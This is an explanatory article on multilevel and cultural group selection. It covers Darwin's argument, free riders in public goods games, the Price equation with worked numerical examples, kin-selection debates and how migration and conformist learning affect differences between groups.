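# Multilevel selection and whether norm-bound groups outcompete unconstrained ones

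## What is claimed when rule-following groups are said to win

Multilevel selection is selection acting both on individuals within groups and on groups within a population. Biologists have used the idea to explain why animals, including humans, sometimes help others even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. In cultural group selection, which applies the idea to human customs, socially learned traits spread because the groups that have them survive, grow, conquer, attract migrants or are imitated more often than groups that lack them. Many theorists of cultural evolution think this process did much to spread the rules of cooperation that large human societies depend on. In short, the theory is that norm-bound groups, whose members follow and enforce shared rules, outcompete unconstrained ones. That statement covers two claims, and the reasoning behind it directly supports only one.

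### Darwin's tribe

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), imagined two tribes living in the same country, alike except that one had many courageous, sympathetic and faithful members who warned and defended each other. He thought that tribe would conquer the other. More generally, he expected a tribe whose members were ready to give up their lives for the good of all to be "victorious over most other tribes", and he counted such a victory as natural selection. He was answering Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection. Hale recounts in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* that Wallace had denied in 1869 that natural selection could account for the noblest parts of human morality.

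Darwin himself raised the main difficulty, which is that the bravest men go to the front, die in larger numbers than other men, and often leave no children to inherit their courage. He also doubted that faithful parents would rear more children than treacherous parents in the same tribe. So a high standard of morality gives an individual little or no advantage within his tribe, even though it gives the tribe an immense advantage over other tribes.

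Darwin found it easier to explain how intelligence spreads through a tribe than how self-sacrifice does. If one man invents a better snare, the others copy him out of self-interest, and the tribe benefits because each hunter does. They have no self-interested reason to copy a man who dies for the tribe.

Darwin answered that people help others because they learn that those who give help commonly receive it in return and, much more powerfully, because they love praise and dread blame. A man who gave his life out of a desire for glory might stir the same desire in others, and so do more for his tribe than he would by leaving children. Darwin also believed that long-practised habits tend to be inherited, which biologists no longer accept. The modern theory builds on the part about praise, blame and example, which is an account of social learning.

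### The free rider in numbers

Darwin's coward is a free rider, a member who benefits from others' cooperation without contributing to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the problem can arise when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, contributors are likely to lose more than they gain by contributing, and one person's choice has little effect on the choices of the rest. Each member can then reason that the good will arrive anyway if the others do the work, and that one person's effort won't be enough if they don't. David Hume saw in the eighteenth century that the problem is worse in larger groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows that the project fails without him, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for a pretext to leave the burden to the others.

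Experimenters study the problem with the public goods game, in which the whole group gains if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by withholding. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, a study of 182 male volunteers from a German university, used a four-player version. Each player starts with 20 units of money and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally among the four players, regardless of who contributed, so each unit contributed returns only 0.4 of a unit to the giver.

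If all four give everything, each ends with 32 units, whereas each keeps 20 if nobody gives. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the free rider ends with 44 and the givers with 24 each. A lone giver among three free riders ends with 8, and the free riders with 28 each.

Suppose there are two such groups, and a player's earnings determine how many children, or imitators, that player leaves. One group has three givers and a free rider, and the other has one giver and three free riders. The first group earns 116 units in all and the second 92, so the more generous group wins. But across both groups, the four givers earn a total of 80 units and the four free riders earn 128, so generosity becomes less common in the population. If all the givers are in one group and all the free riders in the other, the totals reverse, with 128 for the givers and 80 for the free riders.

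Even if cooperative groups beat uncooperative ones, cooperation will spread only if the groups differ sharply in how many cooperators they contain or something removes the free rider's gain. The Price equation gives the general rule for adding up selection within groups and selection between groups. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, note that in a single anonymous round of a game with this structure, the evolutionarily stable strategy (the one that no rival can displace once everybody uses it) is to give nothing. Yet people in laboratories often cooperate. The two leading explanations they discuss are cultural group selection and a human psychology that evolved among kin and familiar partners and misfires with strangers.

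### From animal restraint to human culture

For much of the twentieth century, biologists were often vague about the level at which selection worked. In a 1962 book, the Scottish biologist Vero Wynne-Edwards claimed that animal populations evolve to avoid overexploiting their resources. Turchin, in *The Controversy over Multilevel Selection*, supports multilevel selection but calls such early versions naive because they simply assumed the benefit to the group. ProSocial World (2022) credits Wynne-Edwards with recognizing that less prudent animals might do well inside a restrained group, though he thought selection between groups was easily the stronger force. In the mid-1960s, John Maynard Smith and George C. Williams argued that group selection depended on implausible assumptions, while W. D. Hamilton explained much helping by the genes that relatives share. Even Wilson and Wilson, who defend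 multilevel selection, describe its rejection in that decade as widespread. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, argues that genetic group selection looks especially weak in humans because people often move between groups. Selfish individuals enter altruistic groups and multiply there, and the genetic differences between groups disappear. Cultural differences can survive migration, since migrants can adopt local customs but not local genes. Brinitzer (2024), in *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, traces the study of cultural evolution to population geneticists of the 1970s and names Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson as leaders of one of its two main schools, the one that uses mathematical models. Boyd and Richerson argue that the usual criticisms of group selection do not apply to equilibrium selection among groups, which is competition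 between groups that are each already stable under a different set of norms. They add that this kind of selection is probably not important in genetic evolution.

### Norms, groups and ways of winning

A norm is a shared rule of conduct that members learn from one another and enforce by approval, blame or punishment. It may require people to give something up, such as time for military service, or to hold back, as when fishermen limit their catch. A norm can differ from what people do. Smith cites the Mukogodo of Kenya, who say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. They probably borrowed the norm of preferring sons from higher-status neighbours. A norm that members merely profess cannot help their group win, because only their conduct can feed or defend the group.

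Here, a group is a set of people who share norms and mostly learn them from one another. It may be a tribe, a religion, a nation or a business firm, and its members need not be kin. When a firm fails, Smith points out, its employees can find other jobs and will probably have no fewer children as a result. After many wars, the victors have absorbed the losers instead of killing them. A group and its customs can therefore lose out and disappear while most of its members live on. In this theory, competition between groups is any process, with or without fighting or hostility, in which differences between groups make some groups' norms more common and others' rarer.

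*Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* distinguishes three ways a group can win: it can grow faster, be imitated by more of its neighbours, or defeat other groups in direct contests such as war. A group can also win by surviving a drought or an epidemic that destroys others, or by attracting migrants who then adopt its ways. Different traits can help in each case. Willingness to plunder, for example, may help a group conquer others but is unlikely to attract migrants.

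### Two senses of "unconstrained"

A group can be unconstrained in two ways. It can lack internal norms, which govern how members treat one another, so that nobody shames cowards or punishes cheats. It can also lack outward restraint, the limits a group accepts on what it does to outsiders. Such a group robs or deceives outsiders whenever it benefits from doing so, even if its members treat one another well. A group can have internal norms, outward restraint, both, or neither.

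| | With outward restraint | Without outward restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **With internal norms** | A tribe whose warriors die for one another and who, once captured, keep the promises they make to the enemy | A disciplined army that does as it likes with the people it defeats |
| **Without internal norms** | A village whose fishermen strip their own waters but stay out of their neighbours' | A horde of raiders who desert one another when the fighting turns |

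All four examples adapt cases from the literature. Darwin mentions prisoners who would rather give themselves up than break their parole, and he contrasts disciplined soldiers with "undisciplined hordes". The village resembles Alanya in Turkey, which Smith says overfished its stocks in the 1970s. The village's good behaviour toward its neighbours is an assumption added here.

Darwin's argument concerns how members of a group treat one another. He wrote that disciplined soldiers win chiefly because each man has confidence in his comrades, and a soldier can have that confidence however his army treats its enemies. This reasoning gives a tribe that keeps its promises to outsiders no advantage over an equally disciplined tribe that breaks them. Raihani and Bshary observe that models of cultural group selection predict help only for members of one's own group and allow for harm to everyone else,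 which researchers call parochial altruism. A reader who hears that "moral" groups outcompete "immoral" ones can easily take evidence that constraints within a group help it win as evidence that constraints on how it treats outsiders do too.

Whether a rule counts as outward restraint or an internal norm depends on how one defines the group. A country that cuts its emissions for the sake of other countries shows outward restraint, but it is obeying an internal norm if one treats all countries as a single group. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes climate change as a free-rider problem among nations but apparently not among individuals, since the people who burn the fuel now are mostly not those who will suffer the effects.

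### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case for the success of norm-bound groups runs as follows.

1. Groups differ lastingly in their norms.
2. Enforcement keeps those norms stable within each group.
3. Groups with cooperative norms do better than groups without them.
4. Their success spreads the norms.

If all four premises hold, cooperative norms become more common over time. Any one of them can fail on its own, and support for one is often weak support for the next.

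The first premise matters because competition cannot favor some groups over others if all groups are alike. In the simulations in *Super-additive cooperation*, competition between groups alone sustained cooperation within them only under narrow conditions. These included fairly low migration and contests whose outcomes were very sensitive to differences in resources.

The second premise is the modern reply to Darwin's difficulty. If members punish anyone who breaks a rule, and anyone who fails to punish a rule-breaker, they do better by following the rule than by breaking it, and the brave man no longer does worse than the coward. Smith quotes Boyd to the effect that, on this understanding, the theory predicts that norms maintained by self-interest will tend to benefit the group, not that people will be altruists. But such punishment can hold almost any rule in place, including a ruinous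 one. Darwin passed over this possibility when he assumed that a tribe would praise whatever seemed to serve the general good. The modern theory relies on competition between groups, rather than the tribe's own judgement, to select beneficial rules over ruinous ones.

On the third premise, Smith calls the evidence that cultural groups displace one another irrefutable in some cases, and cites the replacement of hunting and gathering by agriculture and the colonisation of the Americas. But the winners in those cases were also larger and had better technology as well as better organisation, so the examples do not isolate the effect of cooperative norms. Darwin was careful to claim victory for the faithful tribe only with "other circumstances being equal". He credited the expansion of the nations of his own day mainly to their practical arts, and admitted that it is very difficult to judge why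 one tribe has succeeded and another has not.

The fourth premise does not quite follow from the third, because a group can flourish for generations without anybody adopting its rules. The presence of good rules also does not show that competition between groups produced them. Alanya's fishermen developed a system of fishing rights through about a decade of trial and error, and it benefits everyone and exposes cheats quickly. Smith reads this as the result of rational self-interest, with no rival group to beat and no successful neighbour to copy. In a more mixed case from California, users of a groundwater basin worked out rules for sustainable extraction among themselves, again without competition between groups, and surrounding districts later borrowed and adapted those rules. Smith allows that the borrowing could count as cultural group selection, though the invention could not.

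## How selection within and between groups is added up

In every mixed group, cooperators lose ground to free riders, but groups with more cooperators do better. Whether cooperation spreads depends on which effect is larger. George Price devised an equation that adds the two effects. *Price's equation made clear* (2020) explains that biologists now use it as the formal foundation of both group selection and kin selection, W. D. Hamilton's theory of help among relatives.

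### The Price equation

The average value of a trait can change from one generation to the next for two reasons. Individuals with more of the trait may leave more offspring than others, which is selection. Offspring may also differ from their parents, which Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, calls transmission. In symbols,

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

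Here z is an individual's value of the trait, w is its fitness (the number of offspring it leaves), a bar marks an average over the population, and Δ marks a change. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The last term is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

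The units in this equation need not be individuals. Price also applied it to groups. Let P be the share of cooperators in a group and W the average fitness of its members. A group's "offspring" are all the offspring its members leave, and the share of cooperators among them is lower than P because free riders outbreed cooperators inside the group. So what looks like imperfect transmission from the group's point of view is really selection among its members:

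w̄ Δp̄ = Cov(W, P) + E(W ΔP)

The covariance now measures selection between groups, and the last term measures selection within them. Larger groups count for more in both terms. The equation holds for any population, so showing that cooperation will spread also requires knowing how cooperation affects fitness.

### Two groups of a hundred

In the additive model, a cooperator bears a cost c and creates a benefit b, which the whole group shares equally, including the cooperator. Free riders bear no cost and get the same share. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (2024) describes this model as perhaps the simplest way to represent a conflict between individual and group interests, and therefore as an extreme test of how a population's structure affects the outcome.

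Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Everyone has a baseline fitness of 10, c is 1 and b is 5. The 80 cooperators in the first group create 400 units of benefit, or 4 for each member. The 20 in the second group create 100, or 1 for each member.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
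| Offspring per cooperator | 13 | 10 | 12.4 on average |
| Offspring per free rider | 14 | 11 | 11.6 on average |
| All offspring | 1,320 | 1,080 | 2,400 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 1,040 (78.8%) | 200 (18.5%) | 1,240 (51.7%) |

Cooperators have become rarer within each group but more common in the population as a whole. This is because the first group produced more offspring than the second, most of them cooperators, and so now makes up a larger share of the population.

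The two terms of the Price equation show how close selection within groups came to offsetting selection between them. The groups' average fitnesses are 13.2 and 10.8, each 1.2 away from the overall average of 12, and their shares of cooperators are each 0.3 away from the average of 0.5. The covariance between groups is 1.2 × 0.3, or 0.36. Within each group, the change in the share of cooperators multiplied by the group's average fitness is −0.16. The sum is 0.20, and dividing it by the average fitness of 12 gives an increase of 0.0167, which raises the share of cooperators from 50% to 51.7%.

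### The condition for cooperation to spread

The same steps work with letters in place of numbers. A group's average fitness is the baseline plus (b − c)P, so selection between groups contributes (b − c) times the variance of P between groups. Inside a group, a cooperator always has c fewer offspring than a free rider, and selection there contributes −cP(1 − P). P(1 − P) is the variance within the group, so on average over the groups the contribution is −c times the variance within groups. Adding the two,

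w̄ Δp̄ = (b − c) × (variance between groups) − c × (variance within groups)

or, since the two variances add up to the total variance,

w̄ Δp̄ = b × (variance between groups) − c × (total variance)

F_ST is the share of all variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if the groups are alike, and 1 if each group is uniform and the groups differ. Dividing the last line by the total variance shows that cooperation spreads if

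F_ST × b > c

In the worked case, the variance between groups is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so F_ST is 0.36. Multiplying F_ST by the benefit of 5 gives 1.8, which exceeds the cost of 1. With the same two groups, cooperation would have declined if the benefit had been below about 2.8.

The condition also explains the public goods game described earlier, where one group had three givers and a free rider and the other had one giver and three free riders. F_ST there is 0.25, and each unit a player gives up creates 1.6 units for the group. Multiplying the two gives 0.4, which is less than the one unit given up. When all the givers are in one group, F_ST rises to 1 and the product is 1.6, which is more than the one unit given up.

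A large benefit to the group therefore cannot make up for a lack of differences between groups. If people sort into groups of n at random, the expected F_ST is 1/n, and the condition becomes b/n > c. Since b/n is the share of the benefit that comes back to the cooperator, cooperation spreads in random groups only if the cooperator gets back more than it gives up. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, cooperation spreads in random groups of four, where a cooperator gets back 1.25, but not in random groups of a hundred, where it gets back 0.05.

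Smith gives the standard names for these cases, weak and strong altruism. In weak altruism, cooperators do worse than the free riders beside them but better than they would have done by free riding. In strong altruism, they do worse on both comparisons, so it can evolve only if cooperators tend to be grouped with other cooperators. Many of the sacrifices Darwin had in mind, such as dying for the tribe, are strong altruism, at least if nobody rewards the hero or his family.

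### When successful groups cannot grow

The calculation assumed that all 1,320 of the first group's offspring survived. Suppose instead that each group has land for exactly 100 people. Both groups return to 100 members, with cooperators making up 78.8% of the first and 18.5% of the second. The overall share of cooperators is now 48.7%, lower than at the start. Cooperation made the first group more productive but did not give it more members, so the covariance between groups is zero and only the loss within groups remains.

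Frank makes the same point with a model of restraint. Each person takes a share of the group's output in proportion to how hard he competes with his neighbours, but the group produces less as everyone competes more. Selection within groups balances selection between groups when competitiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals 1 − r, where r is the same ratio of variances as F_ST. If r is 0.36, competitiveness would settle at 0.64. But if space or resources limit what a group can produce however little its members compete, competitiveness rises towards 1.

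Norms that give a group an advantage spread only if the group has room to expand. For example, if an island is already full, customs that merely make a tribe there happier and better fed do not become more common.

### Why the gain runs out

If nobody moves between the two groups, the rise in the overall share of cooperators in the worked case is temporary, even if both groups can grow without limit. The share climbs for several generations and reaches about 59% in the eighth. By then more than four in five people belong to the first group, so its faster growth can raise the overall share only a little further. Meanwhile, the share of cooperators within that group has been falling since the start. The overall share is below 50% by the eighteenth generation and then heads towards zero.

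Bacteria show the same temporary rise. *Pseudomonas putida* releases iron-gathering substances called pyoverdines, which neighbouring cells that make none can also use. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues, 2019) reviews models in which many small populations of producers and non-producers grow separately. In these models, the overall share of producers can increase for a while, and experiments with *P. putida* confirmed this qualitatively. Producers can persist over the long run if new populations keep forming as part of a life cycle.

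Forming new groups helps selection between groups by restoring the differences that selection within groups wears away. *The Efficacy of Group Selection is Increased by Coexistence Dynamics within Groups* (Powers, Penn and Watson, 2012) simulates a life cycle in which individuals reproduce in groups for some time, then all disperse into a common pool and form new groups. The mixing has to happen before free riders take over completely, because after that all the groups are equally unproductive.

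How the new groups form matters just as much. If the 2,400 offspring in the worked case sort into groups that differ as much as the original two, cooperation rises again in the next generation. If they sort at random into groups of a hundred, F_ST drops to about 0.01, far below the 0.2 needed for cooperation to rise. New groups can also form when a small party splits off from an existing group. The party may by chance contain a much higher proportion of cooperators than its parent group, so the daughter groups differ.

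Powers and colleagues partly removed the need for small groups. In the usual models, free riders eventually eliminate the cooperators in a group. If the two types can instead coexist indefinitely, the pool never runs out of cooperators, and randomly formed groups still differ somewhat even when they are fairly large. But cooperators in their model gain in absolute terms from their own cooperation, so the result applies only to weak altruism.

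### Competing with one's own descendants

Once a cooperative group expands, its neighbours are likely to be its own offshoots, which creates another difficulty. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, explain it first for individuals. Suppose offspring settle near their parents, so that neighbours are usually relatives. Helping a neighbour then usually means helping a relative, which should favour altruism. But the neighbour's extra offspring need room, and they take it from other neighbours, who are usually relatives too. If competition is exactly as local as help, the two effects cancel, and altruism doesn't spread however large its benefit. Biologists call this the cancellation effect.

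The same thing can happen between groups. Consider four groups of 100, two with 80% cooperators and two with 20%, and suppose each pair of neighbouring groups has room for 200 people in total. If each cooperative group borders an uncooperative one, it expands at its neighbour's expense and the overall share of cooperators rises to 51.7%, as before. If the two cooperative groups border each other, and the two uncooperative groups do too, both pairs are evenly matched. Every group stays at 100, and the overall share falls to 48.7%, as it did when no group could grow. F_ST is 0.36 in both arrangements.

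Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, modelled groups arranged in a circle. At each step, either an individual's offspring replaces someone in its own group, a copy of a whole group replaces another group, or two individuals from neighbouring groups swap places. They compared a local version of the model, where the new group replaces a neighbour of its parent, with a global version, where it can replace any group. With more than three groups, cooperation needed a higher benefit-to-cost ratio in the local version. The gap closed in some extreme cases: when nobody migrated, when migration was heavy enough to mix the population thoroughly, and when individuals reproduced so much more often than groups that nearly every group was uniform by the time groups competed.

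Their formula shows why the benefit must be larger when competition is local. When competition is global, the result depends on r₀, how closely related two members of the same group are compared with the population at large. When competition is local and there are many groups, r₀ − r₁ replaces r₀ in one part of the formula, where r₁ is the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. If r₀ were 0.36 and r₁ were 0.30, the benefit would have to be six times as large as under global competition with the same r₀. But r₀ tends to be somewhat higher when competition is local, which partly offsets this increase.

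This is a serious problem for the usual way of applying the theory. Researchers measure F_ST, which is higher for culture than for genes, and use it to calculate how large the benefit of cooperation must be for cooperation to evolve. This method assumes that every group competes equally with every other, but Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that human groups mostly fight their neighbours. The Enga of Papua New Guinea made war within their own ethnic group, and feuds among the Shilluk, whose settlements lie in a line along the Nile, usually took place between adjacent settlements. Akdeniz and van Veelen's model arranges groups in a circle, which they admit is unrealistic for most places, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the error. But estimates based on F_ST alone make the conditions for cooperation look more favourable than they are.

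### How many groups there are

So far cooperators were common from the start. Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, asked whether a single cooperator could take over a population of free riders. In their model individuals with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and their offspring stay in the group. When a group reaches its maximum size it sometimes splits in two, and a group chosen at random then disappears. A group with more cooperators grows faster and so splits more often. Selection favours a cooperator, in the sense that its descendants are more likely to take over than those of a mutant with no effect on fitness, if

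b/c > 1 + n/m

where n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups. (The benefit b here goes only to the other members of the group.) The formula holds when selection is weak, splitting is rare, nobody migrates, and there are many groups with many members.

If a population of 1,000 is split into 100 groups of 10, the benefit need be only 1.1 times the cost, but it must be 11 times the cost if the same population is split into 10 groups of 100. Larger groups make it harder for one cooperator's descendants to take over from within, because selection is against them at every step. With more groups, a cooperative group has more rivals to replace, and its advantage helps it each time.

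The prospects become very poor when there are few groups. The exact condition without migration has m − 2 where the simple formula has m. With three groups of 100, the benefit would have to exceed 101 times the cost, and with two groups no benefit would be enough. A contest between two great powers, however fierce, is therefore a poor example of the process the theory describes. The side with better norms may still win, but a single victory is weak evidence about which norms spread in general, because accidents are as likely as norms to decide it and no competitor remains afterward.

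Migration makes the condition harder to meet by adding the ratio of the migration rate to the splitting rate to the right-hand side. If an offspring is five times as likely to migrate as a full group is to split, the figure for 100 groups of 10 rises from 1.1 to 6.1. All these figures concern cooperators who help everyone in their group however the others behave. Conditional strategies can do much better. In *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, Zhang and Perc (2016) let players adjust their contributions to those of others. The strategy that came to dominate resisted exploitation by free riders but could still reach full contribution, which allowed it to beat other strategies in conflicts between groups.

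### Competition may not find the best mix

*Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) shows that competition between groups, however strong it is, may not produce the groups that do best. The model has a very large number of very large groups. Within each group, the share of cooperators, x, falls because free riders do better, while groups with higher average payoffs replace groups with lower ones. The number λ measures the strength of selection between groups relative to selection within them.

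Cooperation survives only if λ exceeds a threshold,

λ* = θ × (a free rider's advantage in a group of cooperators) ÷ (G(1) − G(0))

G(1) is the average payoff in a group made up entirely of cooperators and G(0) the average payoff in a group without any. θ reflects how rare highly cooperative groups were at the start. It is 1 if groups were spread evenly over all possible mixtures, and higher if few of them were close to full cooperation. Below the threshold every group ends with no cooperators. Above it, the average payoff of the population settles at

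G(1) × (1 − λ*/λ) + G(0) × λ*/λ

So as λ increases, the average payoff rises from that of a group of free riders towards that of a group of cooperators, but never goes above it. This upper limit matters only when a mixed group would do better than a group of cooperators, which can happen when a few people can do a job and more would get in each other's way.

Suppose people meet in pairs. Two cooperators get 0.5 each, two free riders get nothing, and when a free rider meets a cooperator, the free rider gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. A group made up entirely of cooperators averages 0.5 each. The best group, in which two-thirds cooperate, averages about 0.67. If groups start spread evenly over all mixtures, the threshold λ* is 5. The average payoff across all groups is 0.25 when λ is 10 and 0.45 when λ is 50, and it stays below 0.5 however large λ becomes. As λ grows, most groups come to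 have about one-third cooperators, half the share in the best group.

This happens because the share of cooperators within a group only falls. A group with the ideal mixture will soon have too few cooperators, and only groups that started with more than the ideal share can replace it. The population therefore depends on overly cooperative groups to produce groups with the ideal mixture, and their lower payoff limits the payoff of the whole population. Cooney and colleagues call this the shadow of lower-level selection. *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021) extends the proof to a wide class of payoffs in which free riders always do better than the cooperators in their group.

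Some groups do best with a mixture of cooperators and free riders. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (2019) finds that in games between two players with two strategies each, competition between groups never produces the best mixture, however strong the competition is. In one kind of game, the outcome is too much cooperation instead of too little. But Boza and Számadó, in *Beneficial laggards* (2010), simulated groups that obtain a benefit once enough members contribute, and found that selection at both levels could lead to a stable mixture with about as many cooperators as the group needed. The free riders did the group no harm and saved it some wasted effort. Whether competition between groups can produce the best mixture therefore depends on how the benefits of cooperation arise, and we should not assume that it fails to do so in every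 human institution.

Cooney and colleagues also varied how much effort cooperators make. More effort increases the group's gains from cooperation, but also the temptation to free ride. For a given strength of competition between groups, a second-best level of effort gives the highest average payoff in the long run. A group may do better with a rule that asks for less than the ideal effort, because a more demanding rule would not survive.

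### Counting people or counting groups

"The fitter group" can mean two things, which Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, calls multilevel selection 1 (MLS1) and multilevel selection 2 (MLS2). In MLS1, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. The two groups of a hundred are an example, and so is a population in which the members of productive groups disperse and join new ones. In MLS2, a group's fitness is the number of offspring groups it leaves. Akdeniz and van Veelen place their own model, the circle of groups that copy and replace one another, in MLS2.

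Counting groups and counting people can give different results. Suppose one monastery grows from 50 monks to 500, while another stays at 50 but founds five daughter houses of 20 monks each. The first has added more monks, but the second has produced more monasteries. Likewise, when victors absorb a defeated tribe, a count of groups shows a loss at once, but a count of people shows no change until the newcomers start to behave differently.

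Arguments for the success of norm-bound groups often shift between counting groups and counting people. Records of tribes that vanished or firms that failed are evidence about groups, while the condition F_ST × b > c concerns the number of people who follow a norm. Connecting the two requires knowing what happened to the members of the losing group and what rules they followed afterwards. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, the two are connected because groups split when their members multiply. Human groups do not always split as they grow, since a nation can double in population without founding a second nation.

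### Is it kin selection under another name?

Many biologists think multilevel selection is only another way of describing kin selection. Kin selection models assign fitness only to individuals and treat the group as part of their surroundings. Under Hamilton's rule, a behaviour spreads if rB > C, where C is the fitness the actor loses, B is the fitness others gain, and r is their relatedness to the actor.

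The worked case can be retold this way without mentioning selection between groups. The average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators and the average free rider in a group with 32%. The cooperator therefore gains 3.4 offspring from the group and gives up 1, while the free rider gains 1.6 and gives up none. As a result, cooperators have 12.4 offspring on average and free riders 11.6, so cooperation rises to 51.7%. The difference between 68% and 32% is 0.36, which equals F_ST. In this model it is also the relatedness r, if B includes the share that comes back to the cooperator. Frank concludes that the two methods are exactly equivalent.

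The sharpest exchange concerned Traulsen and Nowak's model. They presented group selection as a distinct process and doubted that the methods of kin selection could derive their results. Lehmann, Keller, West and colleagues then used those methods to derive all the results in *Group selection and kin selection* (2007). Because offspring in the model stay in their parents' group, and splitting and migration are rare, everyone in a group soon descends from a single ancestor, so help goes to kin. They argued that speaking of a separate mechanism would only confuse a subject that had been rather clear twenty years before. They also noted that help did so well in the model because groups competed with one another across the whole population. Relatives therefore did not compete for the same places, which would have cancelled the benefit of helping them.

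They were plainly right about that model, but this doesn't settle the general question. Smith describes a range of opinion, from Andy Gardner and others, who hold that the two approaches are always mathematically equivalent, to Nowak, van Veelen and others, who hold that they are equivalent only under narrow conditions. They disagree mainly about cases in which costs and benefits are not additive. For instance, two people may be able to lift a log that neither can move alone, so the value of one person's help depends on whether the other helps, and B and C are no longer fixed amounts. Gardner's side calculates them by regression, a statistical method for fitting average effects to data, and recovers Hamilton's rule in every case. Their opponents reply that the resulting B and C have no natural meaning, since they change with the make-up of the population, and that the method can misdescribe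 how the behaviour works.

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "altruistic". David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober call a behaviour altruistic if it puts a person at a disadvantage relative to others in the same group. In kin selection theory, the word applies only if the behaviour reduces the person's lifetime number of offspring. Someone who builds a dam that protects everyone's fields, including his own, is an altruist by the first definition, since his neighbours benefit without working, but may not be one by the second. Both sides can still agree about whether such behaviour will spread.

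This dispute matters less to the claim about norm-bound groups than its intensity suggests. If the kin selectionists are right, the condition F_ST × b > c still applies under a different name. Restating it in terms of kin selection doesn't imply that cooperation must be confined to families. Smith defines relatedness as how much more the people who interact share the trait than expected from its frequency in the population, and this applies to customs as well as genes. Two people with no family tie who learned the same norm in the same village are therefore related in the sense the formula requires. Critics of group selection do establish that calling something selection between groups adds no extra force. Cooperators must still benefit other cooperators more than they benefit free riders.

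### Do groups replicate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more radical objection. Akdeniz and van Veelen quote him as saying that group selection "has no useful role to play in psychology or social science". In his view, natural selection explains so much because it works on things that copy themselves. Genes make copies with occasional errors, and over many generations the versions that copy best come to predominate. Tribes and empires don't copy themselves this way. People call them successful because they became large, rich or powerful, not because they left many copies. Saying that the fitter society won therefore adds nothing to the historian's account of how it won.

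One reply is that selection between groups can matter even if groups do not replicate. In MLS1 only people multiply, and the groups may dissolve in every generation. Frank stresses that the mathematics works for almost any grouping, even one without clear boundaries or continuity over time. This answers the objection as worded, but if the equation fits almost any grouping, showing that it fits tribes does not show that tribes are important.

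A better reply, for human groups, is that the norm is what gets copied. Cooney and colleagues treat a group that adopts another's mix of strategies as equivalent to one group dying while the other reproduces. By that standard, Roman law could spread without Rome producing copies of itself. Human groups also sometimes split and found new settlements that keep the parent group's customs, and Akdeniz and van Veelen consider it a realistic possibility in some cases that one group replaces another.

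Even after these replies, Pinker can fairly ask for evidence that groups' customs last long enough for selection to act on them. As Frank explains, George Williams, an early critic of group selection, counted something as a gene only if selection changed its frequency several times faster than the gene itself changed from within. A norm would have to pass a similar test. If rival groups displace each other once every five hundred years but each rewrites its rules every fifty, the winner's rules at the end may have little to do with those that helped it win.

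## Whether culture keeps groups different enough

The first premise, that groups keep different norms over time, holds only if cultural differences survive migration. Whether they do depends on how completely newcomers adopt local ways and on whom learners copy.

### What migration does

In the earlier example, one group of a hundred had 80 cooperators and the other had 20. Suppose there is no selection, but each generation ten people picked at random from each group move to the other, and they and their children go on behaving as before. After one exchange the groups have 74 and 26 cooperators, and F_ST has dropped from 0.36 to 0.23. After a second it is 0.15, below the 0.2 that cooperation needed to spread in that example. Migration reduces genetic differences between groups in roughly the same way.

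If every migrant adopts the local mix of behaviour, the groups stay at 80 and 20 however many people move. If only half do, F_ST still drops below 0.2, but in the third generation instead of the second. So for the groups to stay different, either nearly all newcomers must adopt local norms or something else must restore the differences that migration reduces.

Many people can marry into a group without changing its customs. Khan points out in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* that children get half their genes from each parent, but when a dominant group absorbs women from outside, their children often speak only their fathers' language and hold only their fathers' values.

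Modern migrants usually change less completely. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (Kunst and Mesoudi, 2024) reviews research on acculturation, the changes that follow when people from different cultures meet. Large studies suggest that most migrants keep part of their heritage while adopting part of the majority's culture. Majorities change too, but researchers have studied this much less. Which part migrants adopt matters for the theory, because a family that keeps its own cooking but pays its taxes like everyone else does not weaken the norms that help a country compete.

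Groups can also stay different when people often move between them. The Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, frequently change camps, yet *Why cultural distance can promote* cites evidence that their camps differ markedly in how much people give in public goods games. Newcomers may adjust to the camp they join, or people may choose camps where others behave as they do, and either would keep F_ST high.

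### Copying the majority

Conformist transmission means that learners adopt the most common behaviour at a higher rate than its share of the group. If 74% of adults cooperate and each child copies one adult picked at random, about 74% of the children will cooperate. If each child instead looks at three adults and does what most of them do, about 83% will. In the other group, where 26% of adults cooperate, only about 17% of the children will. With this rule, and with ten people still changing places every generation, cooperation settles at about 94% in one group and 6% in the other. The difference disappears only if at least a sixth of each group moves every generation.

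Laboratory evidence that people learn by copying the majority is mixed. Volunteers, most of them students, tend to copy successful people when they can see how well others have done, and follow the majority mainly when they cannot. This is a difficulty for the theory, because the most successful person in a mixed group is often a free rider.

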